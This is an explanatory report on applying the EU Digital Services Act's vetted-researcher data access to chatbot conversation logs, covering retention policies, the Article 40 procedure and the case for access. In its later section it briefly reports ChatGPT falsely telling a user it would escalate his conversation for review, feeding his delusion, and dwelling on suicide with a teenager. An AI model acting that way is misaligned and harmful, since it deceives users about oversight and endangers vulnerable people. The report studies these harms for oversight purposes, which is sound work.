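# The EU's vetted-researcher access rules as a model for outside study of chatbot conversations

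## Chat logs and the EU law on access to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's regulation on online intermediaries, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers unpublished data for studying risks to society. The EU adopted the regulation in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Article 40 does not mention chatbots. In a notice of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the resulting duties. The question now is whether the EU's conditions for access to platform data could also let independent researchers study harmful chatbot replies in real conversations without exposing the people who took part.

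### What a chat log contains

A chat log is the stored record of a user's prompts and a chatbot's replies, with metadata such as the time, the account and the model version. Christakis (2026) compares five consumer chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and also counts uploaded files and images, voice recordings, IP addresses, rough location, the "memory" of facts about the user that a chatbot keeps between conversations, and the flags that automatic filters attach to suspected abuse. Much of this is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

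A chatbot's provider holds all of its chat logs. Users can read and delete their own conversations, and some of the provider's workers can read them too. Christakis found that all five providers examined reserve the right to have humans review chats, and that the major companies now train new models on consumer chats by default. Independent researchers have no comparable access unless users give them copies of their own chats.

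Anyone who can see a public post can in principle collect and count it, but a chat log has no such audience. A log is closer to a search query, and the comparison matters legally now that the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Christakis gives the example of someone who types three words about a headache and nausea into a search box. Writing to a chatbot, the same person may add that the symptoms have lasted three weeks, that their spouse does not know, and that they have no money for a specialist until next month. Christakis calls this a difference in kind, which is probably too strong. Months of queries from one account can also reveal a lot about a person, and the two products are merging, since ChatGPT now searches the web and Google has built Gemini into its search pages. Still, a single chat can contain a medical history, a family situation and a state of mind in the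 user's own words, which a single query rarely does.

A chatbot also composes its answers, while a search engine mostly links to pages that other people wrote. This difference may matter more for safety research. If a search engine leads someone to a page that encourages self-harm, other people can find and inspect that page, but if a chatbot writes the encouragement, the text may exist only in that person's log.

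### How long providers keep the logs

Retention depends on the company, on the user's settings and on what has happened to the chat in the meantime. Three sets of published rules show the spread: OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Service and source | Saved chats | After the user deletes a chat | Copies that can last longer |
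|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from OpenAI | Stay until the user deletes them | Permanent deletion within 30 days | Chats already stripped of identity; chats the company needs for security or legal reasons |
| Gemini, from Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats that human reviewers have read remain | Up to 3 years for those reviewed chats |
| Claude, from Anthropic | The user can delete them at any time | Deletion from back-end storage within 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years for flagged chats and 7 for their safety scores |

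Temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, are deleted sooner. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days, and Google keeps them for 72 hours.

The chats that remain after a year are therefore an uneven selection. Some users delete their chats and others never do. Google keeps chats that a reviewer has read even if the user deletes them, although it first disconnects them from the account. Anthropic's two-year rule covers chats that its automatic systems flag as apparent breaches of its usage policy. These flags can miss harmful replies, because a chatbot can give one to a user who hasn't broken the policy.

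Courts can override these schedules. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company in 2025 to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted and that OpenAI's own policy had promised to erase. OpenAI reported in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that its obligations under the order ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company was still storing a limited set of chats from April to September under legal hold, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

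### What safety analysis of chat logs means

Researchers analyze these logs for safety by finding out how often a chatbot gives harmful replies, in what circumstances, and what earlier exchanges led to them. A harmful reply might encourage self-harm, go along with a user's delusion, give dangerous medical advice, or treat a fourteen-year-old as an adult.

Each part of that task requires different data from the log. To calculate a rate, the researcher has to know how many conversations of the relevant kind took place, including the many that went well. The circumstances can be established partly from metadata, such as the hour, the model version and whether the account belongs to a minor. To study build-up, the researcher needs the whole conversation, and sometimes several conversations over weeks, because a reply that looks harmless alone can be the last step in a gradual deterioration.

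Harmful replies are harder to study when they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000, or 1,000 a day. A researcher who drew 10,000 conversations at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no dangerous advice.

Researchers can study chatbots to some extent without logs, by writing test prompts and recording the replies. Such tests can show that a model is capable of failing in a given way, but not how often it fails in actual use, because invented prompts do not come in the same mix as real ones. The companies could measure this rate from their logs, and they already do related work. Google, for example, has reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful. But outsiders cannot check the results, or use the data to study questions that the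 company has not thought of or would rather not ask.

### The Digital Services Act in outline

The DSA places more duties on larger online services, and the heaviest fall on those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates a service of that size as a very large online platform (VLOP) or a very large online search engine (VLOSE); "designated service" covers both. Out-Law News, in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, put the number of designated services at 28 after the August 2026 round. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Google, Meta, X, TikTok, Temu and Booking.com among the companies behind them. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation.

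At the centre of those duties is the idea of systemic risk. Article 34 requires the provider to look for risks that stem from the design of its service, from the way the service functions, or from the use people make of it. The provider must do so at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, under the text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), published by a research centre of the Commission, set out the risks that count:

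- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, among them privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, to minors, or to people's physical and mental well-being.

The last of these comes closest to the harmful replies described above, although the legislators drew up the list with no chatbot in view.

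Article 35 requires a provider that has found a risk to take measures to reduce it. An independent auditor then examines whether the provider has met its obligations and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the provider must respond within a month, either by adopting the auditor's recommendations or by justifying its refusal. The provider later publishes the risk assessment, the measures and the audit report, but it can leave confidential material out of the public versions.

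This arrangement has an evident weakness, because the company writes its own risk assessment from data only it holds, and pays the auditor. The legislators saw outside research as a partial remedy. In the text the Council of the European Union released in September 2022, the recitals, which explain the articles, list studies by vetted researchers among the sources auditors should be able to use.

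The Commission and national authorities share supervision under the DSA. The Commission enforces the special duties of designated services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator that supervises the services based in its territory. The coordinators meet with the Commission in the European Board for Digital Services, whose *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes enforcement as a shared task. The coordinator of the country where a designated service has its EU base decides whether a researcher gets that service's non-public data, even though the Commission polices most of what the same company does under the DSA.

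### Why the EU wrote Article 40

Before the DSA, outside researchers depended on whatever data the companies chose to offer. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, this limited third parties' ability to analyse how platforms' choices affected the online world. Two companies withdrew such offers after the EU had adopted the DSA. In February 2023 Twitter announced the end of free access to the programming interface through which academics had collected posts for years. In August 2024 Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers and journalists follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. These later decisions cannot explain why the legislators wrote Article 40, but they bore out the worry behind it, that a company can withdraw voluntary access at any time.

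In the recitals of the Council of the European Union text, the legislators say research is important for "bridging information asymmetries", meaning that companies know far more about the risks of their services than regulators or the public do. They add that a provider's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal when the data are necessary for the research. Their example of what a researcher might ask for is the number of people who viewed a piece of content before the platform took it down. That is far less sensitive than a private conversation about suicide, and the article itself refers only to "data".

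Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Under Article 40(12), researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, ask the company directly for publicly accessible data, such as the number of shares and reactions on public pages. Under Article 40(4), they apply to a Digital Services Coordinator for non-public data. The coordinator checks, among other things, the applicant's independence and ability to protect the data. If the application succeeds, the applicant becomes a vetted researcher for that project only, and the coordinator sends the company a reasoned request, which is a formal demand for specified data. Researchers have been able to apply for vetted access since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's delegated act, the regulation that sets out the detailed procedure, came into force. Researchers could get chat logs only through Article 40(4), except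 for conversations that users choose to publish through a shared link.

People who agree that chatbots need outside scrutiny still disagree about whether the EU's vetted-researcher rules suit chat logs. Some would give vetted researchers the logs under the conditions that already govern other platform data, because nobody outside the companies can otherwise check how often their chatbots do harm. Others would keep outsiders away from the logs altogether, because people confided in a chatbot without expecting a stranger to read the exchange, and no safeguard can undo a leak. A compromise would let researchers study the logs without receiving them. Researchers would set the questions, the company's systems would process the conversations, and researchers would receive only aggregate results.

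## How a researcher gets non-public data under Article 40

Suppose three researchers at a university in Ghent, a psychiatrist, a computer scientist and a lawyer, want to know how ChatGPT replies to people who write about harming themselves. OpenAI's systems flag some conversations for self-harm, and the team asks for a random sample of 20,000 flagged conversations that users in the EU held over three months. It applies on 1 February 2027, soon after OpenAI's new duties begin. Lawyers can dispute whether Article 40 covers private chats, but this example assumes that it does.

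Article 40 sets the conditions for access, and the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* gives its full wording. The European Commission's delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), sets out the evidence an application needs, the forms of access and most of the deadlines.

Both texts leave the decision to an authority they call the coordinator of establishment. For OpenAI, whose European company is in Dublin, this should be Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* answers applicants' common questions, though the answers do not bind the regulator. In February 2026 the regulator published a longer guide to the vetting criteria, data protection, security and proportionality, according to MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026).

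### The permitted purpose

Article 40(4) allows access for the "sole purpose" of research that contributes to "the detection, identification and understanding of systemic risks in the Union" and to assessing the adequacy, efficiency and effects of the provider's measures against those risks. The regulators interpret that "and" generously, although a strict reading would require every project to do both. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency writes "and/or", and *What are vetted researchers?*, the guidance from BIPT, the Belgian coordinator, uses "or". A study can therefore qualify if it only measures a risk or only tests a safeguard.

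The Ghent team would cite the risk of serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, which Article 34(1) lists. It would also have to link that harm to ChatGPT itself or its use. A general study of self-harm among young Europeans that used the chats only as convenient data would probably fail to qualify, and so would a project to build a better crisis chatbot. The team could also study mitigation, for example whether harmful replies became rarer after OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to talk of suicide.

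The words "in the Union" limit what researchers study. But neither kind of access under Article 40 depends on the researcher's location, as Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. A team in Toronto could make the same application as the team in Ghent if it too studied risks in the EU. It would file directly with the Irish regulator because it has no coordinator of its own. It might face extra work if its institution is missing from the list applicants choose from, which consists of organisations that have applied for or received EU funding. If the personal data would leave the EU, the coordinator must also address the need for a GDPR-compliant transfer mechanism, and checking this can delay the decision.

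According to Coimisiún na Meán's answers, vetted researchers may use the data after approval only for the project they described. If the Ghent team later wanted to study eating disorders in the same 20,000 conversations, it would have to apply again.

### What applicants must prove about themselves

A permitted purpose is one of seven conditions in Article 40(8), and every member of the team has to meet them all.

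The first condition in Article 40 is that researchers belong to a research organisation as defined in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. This means a university, institute or other body whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. The body must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Under *DSA Recital 97*, the term can also cover civil society organisations that carry out scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. A freelance journalist may apply but cannot become a vetted researcher without such an affiliation.

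A researcher can normally prove affiliation with an employment contract, though under the delegated act any other form of legal association with the organisation also counts. In *Example DSA Model Application TikTok*, a fictional application, the team uploads three employment contracts, the statutes of the university and the researchers' profile pages.

Researchers must also be independent from commercial interests. The delegated act asks each of them for a declaration of independence relevant to the specific project. Coimisiún na Meán adds that disclosing a commercial interest does not satisfy the requirement. If the computer scientist in Ghent were a paid adviser to one of OpenAI's competitors, admitting this on the form would not be enough. A declaration alone may not be enough either. The Irish regulator rejected Goanta and Iamnitchi's application for TikTok data partly because they had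 not elaborated enough on their independence (*If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). Seiling and colleagues suggest an organisation's statutes or annual reports as further evidence.

The team has to disclose its funding, naming each funder and giving the amount, nature and duration of the contribution. It also has to state whether the funder has granted the money or is still considering the proposal. If a funder has evaluated the project, the application should include the outcome, if available. Article 40 bars no class of funder by name, but money from a company with a stake in the results could make it harder to meet the independence condition.

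The researchers also commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable period after the work ends, subject to the rights of the service's users under the GDPR. The Ghent team could promise to publish rates, categories of harmful reply and its coding manual, and explain that it would print no user's words. Such an explanation seems necessary, because Goanta and Iamnitchi also lost for not explaining well enough what they would publish in view of data protection. Coimisiún na Meán does not let vetted researchers show the data to a journal's reviewers, so reviewers of the Ghent study would have to judge it without seeing any conversations.

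### Describing the data and showing that it is necessary

Applicants must show that both the data and the length of access are necessary for the research and proportionate to it. Under the delegated act, they describe the data's format and scope and, where possible, its specific attributes and metadata. BIPT also asks whether they need aggregated statistics, anonymised data or pseudonymised data (in which codes replace direct identifiers).

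The Ghent team might request the full text of each flagged conversation, along with the hour, the model version, the category of the flag and whether the account belonged to a minor. It would leave out names, email addresses, IP addresses and uploaded files, and ask OpenAI to replace account numbers with codes. The team would then have to justify asking for 20,000 conversations. If one flagged conversation in 200 contained a harmful reply, 20,000 would yield about 100 such replies, while 2,000 would yield about 10, too few to compare model versions. The team would also have to explain why it needed whole conversations instead of only the flagged message and its reply, and why it wanted access for, say, twelve months.

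Other sources of the same data can weaken an application. On its page for applicants, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán tells researchers to assess first whether publicly accessible data would be enough. Under the delegated act, researchers can still request data that is available elsewhere, but they have to justify the request, for example by showing that the other source is unreliable or in an unsuitable format. A team studying chatbot conversations about self-harm could point out that few people would use a shared link to publish a conversation about hurting themselves.

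To help researchers describe data they have never seen, the delegated act obliges providers to publish a catalogue of the data they hold that researchers may request, with its structure and metadata. The catalogue should cover in particular data related to the risks in the provider's own assessments and to its countermeasures, and the provider must update it regularly. The provider also publishes how it suggests giving researchers access to each kind of data. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access*, for instance, has headings for illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, and public health and minors, and proposes access through the company's own Virtual Compute Environment or through Dropbox.

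Catalogues don't have to be complete, and researchers may ask for data that isn't listed. The Ghent team could request the self-harm flags even if OpenAI's catalogue didn't mention them. Seiling and colleagues advise comparing a provider's catalogue with its other documentation and its employees' presentations to look for data that the catalogue omits. The delegated act lists examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' engagement histories, test results for new features and archives of moderated content, but the list is not exhaustive.

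### Personal data in the application

The remaining condition is that researchers must show they can protect personal data and meet the security and confidentiality requirements of their particular request. This would probably be the longest part of the Ghent team's application.

A conversation about self-harm usually reveals something about the user's health. The GDPR treats health data as a special category that needs extra justification, so the application has to give two legal bases:

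- For personal data in general, the delegated act points to a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(e) or (f) of the GDPR.
- For special categories, it points to substantial public interest or scientific research, under Article 9(2)(g) or (j).

A public university would probably choose the public-interest task and scientific research as its legal bases under the GDPR. OpenAI needs its own basis for handing over the conversations. According to the recitals of the delegated act, Article 40(4) provides one because it places the company under a legal obligation, and the delegated act itself meets the GDPR's requirement for special categories of data on grounds of substantial public interest. None of these bases requires consent from the people who wrote the messages.

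Next, the team has to show that it has assessed the risks to those people. Under the delegated act, one way to do this is a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the planned processing, how it could harm people and the steps that would reduce the harm. The GDPR requires this assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk, and Coimisiún na Meán recommends one in doubtful cases too. A project that reads 20,000 conversations about self-harm would almost certainly be high-risk and so require one.

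The application then describes how the team will protect the data. The delegated act mentions encryption, access controls, backups, plans for responding to a breach, storage periods, destruction of the data, internal review, staff training, and contracts such as non-disclosure agreements. A commitment letter from the university can confirm that the team has the means it describes. The Ghent team might promise to let only its three members read the conversations, not to try to identify anyone, and to destroy its working files when access ended.

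Goanta and Iamnitchi followed the standards that had worked for their grant applications, but the Irish regulator found their proof of security and confidentiality insufficient. They now think of an application as coming from the institution, with a researcher leading it. They advise involving the university's data protection officer, security staff, data managers and lawyers from the start. If the researchers work at several universities, the universities may also need contracts with each other, including on who is liable if the data leak.

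### The forms of access a coordinator can order

The researchers propose a way to receive the data, and the provider may suggest another in its catalogue, but the coordinator of establishment decides case by case. The form of access must suit the sensitivity of the data and still let the researchers carry out their project. The coordinator must also consider the interests of the provider and the service's users.

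In the simplest arrangement, the provider sends the data through an interface and the researchers store it on their own systems. The coordinator can instead require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not freely copy it out. The provider or a third party may run it. The delegated act also allows "other access modalities" that the provider sets up or facilitates, but does not define them further. Seiling and colleagues think these could include test environments for experiments, or linking platform data to survey answers from consenting users.

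If the coordinator chooses a secure processing environment, it must obtain documents attesting that the operator:

- sets access conditions that minimise unauthorised reading, copying, alteration or removal of the data;
- gives each researcher an individual login that opens only the data in the reasoned request;
- keeps identifiable records of access for as long as an audit may need them;
- provides enough computing power for the research;
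- monitors whether these measures work.

The requirement for computing power would matter in Ghent because three people can't read 20,000 long conversations closely. They would probably run a language model inside the environment to sort the conversations, and check some of the results by hand.

OpenAI might suggest that the team analyse the data on the company's own servers. The team might prefer a university computing centre, for fear that OpenAI would see which replies they were examining. BIPT advises applicants in this position to raise the problem in their application, propose an alternative and explain why it suits the sensitivity of the data.

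### From filing to the decision

Each researcher opens an account on the Commission's DSA data access portal, and one of them applies for the group as principal researcher. An application covers a single service, so if the team also wanted data from Google Search, it would file again, though it could reuse much of the text.

The team can send the application directly to Coimisiún na Meán or to the coordinator in its own country. Coimisiún na Meán encourages EU researchers to apply through their own coordinator, because it expects a high volume of applications for the many services based in Ireland. In Belgium, BIPT or one of three other authorities would check that the file was complete and assess whether the team met the conditions. The file and the assessment would then go to Coimisiún na Meán.

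That first assessment is only an opinion. Goanta and Iamnitchi filed with the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to cover their case, but they learned that the Dutch view did not bind anyone and that the whole procedure ran under Irish law. BIPT accepts documents in Dutch, French, German and English, but Coimisiún na Meán considers only those in English or Irish. Goanta and Iamnitchi work full time at Dutch universities but failed to prove their affiliation because their documents were in neither language. The Ghent team should therefore translate its employment contracts before it files, even though its own coordinator could read them.

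The coordinator of establishment has 80 working days to decide, and BIPT counts them from the first submission, so the Belgian assessment takes up part of that time. During this period the Irish regulator can demand more information by written notice under section 187, which the Irish parliament added in 2024 to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). The regulator can also consult a data protection authority or independent experts, who must have no ties to the applicants or the provider. If it needs more than 80 working days, it must give the principal researcher its reasons and a new date.

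The coordinator must give reasons if it refuses. If it approves, it grants the researchers vetted status for this project and sends OpenAI the reasoned request. The request specifies when access must begin and end and what form it takes, and includes a summary of the application. It can also include the researchers' names if OpenAI needs them to provide access. The vetted researchers get a copy under Irish law, and the coordinator publishes an overview on the portal.

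OpenAI might not learn much about the study itself. The summary covers the research topic, the provider and the data requested. An earlier draft of the delegated act also required an abstract of the project. Seiling and colleagues recount the worry that a provider who knew a study's purpose could tamper with the data before delivering it, and the Commission dropped the requirement. The Ghent team could describe its topic in the summary as "responses to users at risk of self-harm" and give the coordinator its detailed hypotheses elsewhere in the form.

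### What the provider may object

OpenAI has 15 days after receiving the reasoned request to ask the coordinator to amend it. Article 40(5) allows this if OpenAI does not have access to the data, or if giving access would lead to significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. If it asks for an amendment, OpenAI must also propose at least one other way to give access, or other data that would serve the purpose.

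The first ground could apply to part of the sample, because some users will have deleted their conversations and OpenAI may have erased them before the request arrived. OpenAI would have to substantiate this, and the coordinator would consider whether the lack of access was permanent or temporary. OpenAI might offer to replace the missing conversations with other flagged ones it still held. Technical restrictions such as encryption can also support this ground.

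On the second ground, OpenAI might argue that the exact scores its filters assign would show outsiders how to word requests to escape detection. It could offer the scores only as low, medium or high. The coordinator would then weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm, and how far the form of access it had ordered already prevented it. OpenAI's argument would be weaker if the scores could not leave a secure processing environment. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal, though they can justify a more protective form of access.

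Users' privacy is not one of the two grounds. The coordinator has to address it earlier, when vetting the application and setting the form of access. A provider that believes the researchers have no right to any data may need a different remedy. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the law firm Matheson, says that in Ireland the provider may have to challenge the reasoned request itself through the appeal routes in the Broadcasting Act, within tight time limits.

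The coordinator decides on the amendment within 15 days. If OpenAI still disagrees, it has five working days to request mediation, for which it pays all the costs. The coordinator may decline to take part. If it agrees, it can invite the researchers, who may also decline. If mediation fails, the coordinator's last decision stands. Either side can go to court at any point.

The table gives the maximum length of each stage, with dates for the Ghent application that leave out public holidays.

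| Stage | Who acts | Maximum time | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Irish coordinator | 80 working days from filing | 24 May 2027 |
| Request for amendment | OpenAI | 15 days | 8 June |
| Decision on the amendment | Irish coordinator | 15 days | 23 June |
| Request for mediation | OpenAI | 5 working days | 30 June |
| Choice of mediator and start | Both | 20 working days | 28 July |
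| Mediation | Both, with the mediator | 40 working days | 22 September |

The stages add up to about eight months. Seiling and colleagues put the total at 175 working days, or close to nine months, but Article 40 gives the two 15-day periods in days, not working days. They call their total an upper bound that researchers can plan around. It is less dependable than that, because the coordinator can extend the first stage and the delegated act sets no limit on the extension. Researchers may then have to wait for the delivery date in the reasoned request.

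### Delivery and withdrawal

OpenAI must notify the coordinator within three working days of opening the access. It must also give the researchers the documentation they need to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. The Ghent team would need to know what OpenAI's systems count as self-harm and whether that definition changed during the three months, because a rise in flagged conversations could reflect a stricter filter instead of more people in distress. If some of the documentation would expose a significant weakness in the service, OpenAI must report this to the coordinator and, where possible, offer alternative information.

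The provider cannot add its own conditions for handling the personal data. It also may not restrict standard analytical tools or set rules for storing and deleting data in ways that could hinder the research, unless the reasoned request contains those limits. If OpenAI failed to deliver the data, the Commission would be responsible for enforcement, as Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* notes.

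The rules contain no express procedure for researchers to add people to a reasoned request or extend it during a project. A doctoral student who joined the Ghent team halfway through would need a new application before seeing any conversation, and the whole team would need one if twelve months proved too short.

The coordinator may investigate a researcher on its own initiative or after a tip, and it must end access early if it finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions. If the computer scientist left Ghent for a job at a chatbot company, for example, both affiliation and independence would be in doubt. The coordinator must let the researcher respond to its findings before it withdraws access.

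## The case for giving vetted researchers chat logs

Supporters of giving vetted researchers chat logs argue that AI companies have much better access to evidence than outsiders do. OpenAI can search millions of conversations for replies that encouraged self-harm, while a psychiatrist outside the company sees such a reply only if a user, a family or a court releases it. The company also chooses which of its findings to publish, and outsiders can't check them. Because the company has a stake in the results, supporters want a public authority to vet researchers and their purposes and decide who gets access.

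Few people have made this whole argument about chat logs specifically. Academics, lawyers and campaigners have made parts of it, but they want different kinds of data, and some would rely on companies' cooperation instead of a law.

### What outsiders can see now

Companies publish reports on how people use their chatbots. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that AI researchers complain that companies release only what they want the public to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says one of them, Anka Reuel of Stanford. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports by two AI companies don't mention erotic conversations, although journalists and earlier researchers have documented them. The paper acknowledges that the companies may have counted these conversations under a broader heading, such as content creation, but outsiders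 can't check.

Published figures can also be wrong by accident. Companies use language models to sort conversations because there are far too many for people to read. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on the logs of 19 users, and the model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts. Two researchers read all 133 and agreed with the model on only 82. Anyone who sees only a company's total can't tell whether it contains errors on that scale.

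Researchers have tried to collect conversations without the companies' help. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, pooled seven existing datasets but got only 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users, too few to study rare failures. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of two companion chatbots, Replika and Character.AI, who chose what to share. Only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

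A single log can still reveal a lot that usage statistics would not show. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler found that when Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review.

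Other logs become public through lawsuits. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT, and his family found the conversations and sued. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that advised the family's lawyers, writes that, according to the court filings, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more often than Adam did. Cases like these show what can go wrong but not how often it does, because people rarely publish a conversation that went well or sue over one.

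In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered it alongside an outside report on that failure. Outsiders can evidently discover such a failure, but only OpenAI has the records to count how many alerts should have been sent but weren't.

### What supporters ask for

The broadest legal demand is in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* by Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), who had taken part in policy discussions with the Commission on how to put Article 40 into practice. They argue that large language models such as ChatGPT "meet all the criteria of the DSA" because the models are intermediary services, have millions of users in the EU, and can create systemic risks, for instance by influencing elections. They call the DSA's failure to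 cover the models a "regulatory blind spot". The Commission has since met part of this demand by designating ChatGPT, but did so because ChatGPT works as a search engine. The paper does not mention chat logs. Even if the DSA covered every large chatbot, a coordinator would still have to find that a particular project needed people's conversations.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the designation gives outside researchers the tools to investigate OpenAI. They take as their model a project by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using vetted access to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could largely answer that question by counting clicks, without reading anyone's conversations. A study of harmful replies would depend on how far the designation covers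 ChatGPT's chat function, and not only its search function, which Vermeulen and Lemoine consider unsettled.

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, testified to a US House subcommittee on 18 November 2025. In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025), she asked Congress to make developers report standard safety metrics, including users' own experiences of harm. She also called for more "vetted researcher access to chatbot training data", so that outsiders can assess how developers perform.

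Training data and chat logs only partly overlap. King and co-authors found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that all six developers they examined train their models on users' chats. But a training set leaves out the chats of people who opted out, and a developer may have cut the link between a chat and its account, which would prevent researchers from following one person over several weeks. King also wants developers to remove whole chats about sensitive matters such as health from their training sets by default. Researchers who received the training data would then find few of the conversations about suicide that they most needed to see. King may have meant chat logs more generally, but the testimony does not resolve the conflict between giving researchers training data and removing sensitive chats from it.

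Moore and colleagues make a narrower request. They suggest that companies commit to sharing anonymised "adverse event data", meaning records of conversations linked to harm, with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They want borderline cases included because these could reveal early warning signs. The records would help researchers understand how conversations go wrong, but not how often, and companies would still choose which cases to share.

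The Center for Humane Technology argues most firmly that researchers need the conversations themselves. It reports that they lack records of what people and chatbots say to each other over time, ideally without identifying details, and that usage statistics are no substitute. It argues that researchers need at least to see transcripts, and that they would learn far more if they could follow an anonymous user across sessions. Yet its preferred solution is a query system that the companies would build together. One of its examples is the US drug regulator's Sentinel System, where researchers submit questions and receive only the answers, so a system that worked the same way would not show them the transcripts.

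Better statistics alone would answer several of the questions behind these requests. A company can count how often its chatbot refers users to a crisis line, and King notes that California already requires operators of companion chatbots to report such referrals every year. Companies can also publish how many conversations their filters flagged before and after a change to the model. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, recommends transparency reports that cover how people use companies' products and tools that let users donate their own data. Neither measure would require outsiders to read conversations without the user's agreement.

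To check whether a company's statistics are right, someone has to read some of the conversations that its filter flagged and some that it passed over. A random sample of 400 flagged conversations would show, to within about five percentage points, what share the filter had flagged correctly. Finding the harmful replies that it missed would take far more reading, because they would be scattered among a huge number of harmless ones. Researchers also need the text to follow a gradual deterioration or to notice a kind of harm for which the company has no category. The case for access to raw conversations is therefore strongest for checking companies' classifications and discovering new harms, and weaker for tracking a known problem from month to month.

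### What a legal duty adds to voluntary sharing

Moore and colleagues and the Center for Humane Technology would rely on companies agreeing to share chat logs, or on users donating theirs. The Center itself says that relying on companies' agreement has worked badly so far. Research partnerships with AI companies are one-off and time-limited, and a researcher needs contacts inside the company even to ask for one. Researchers must trust that the data are complete, and they may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they hope to be invited back. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes companies' access programmes as unresponsive, although it is about researchers who test models rather than study logs. Anthropic has let outside researchers submit questions to be answered from its data, but according to Captain Compliance's *Inside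 750,000 Claude Conversations*, it kept the conversations, ran the analyses and reviewed every output before release.

Pierri and colleagues found a similar preference among the platforms they met, some of which suggested that researchers state hypotheses for the platform to test. Pierri and colleagues distrust this arrangement, known as "independence by permission", because of Meta's work with about two dozen prominent academics on research around the 2020 US election. The published research did not reveal that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election. A later independent study concluded that the research had made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. The collaboration's official observer came to see laws that allow independent research, such as the DSA, as indispensable.

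The Meta case supports a legal duty, but it doesn't show that raw data would have solved the problem, because readers needed to know that the algorithms had changed. Researchers with 20,000 ChatGPT conversations could make the same mistake if OpenAI had tightened its safeguards during the months they were studying without telling them. The delegated act's requirement that providers supply documentation, including records of changes, may matter as much as access to the conversations.

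Seiling and colleagues call Article 40 a significant shift from earlier, unregulated access. For supporters, the main difference is that a designated service must comply with an approved request. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* concludes that platforms are unlikely to give the necessary access voluntarily, given the restrictions they have put on researchers. Without such a duty, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, turned to data donation. Its *Beyond Red Teaming* explains that the centre had long discussed a US law to mandate data access, but Congress had made little progress and no generative AI company yet met the DSA's threshold. ChatGPT has since been designated, which removes the second obstacle in the EU.

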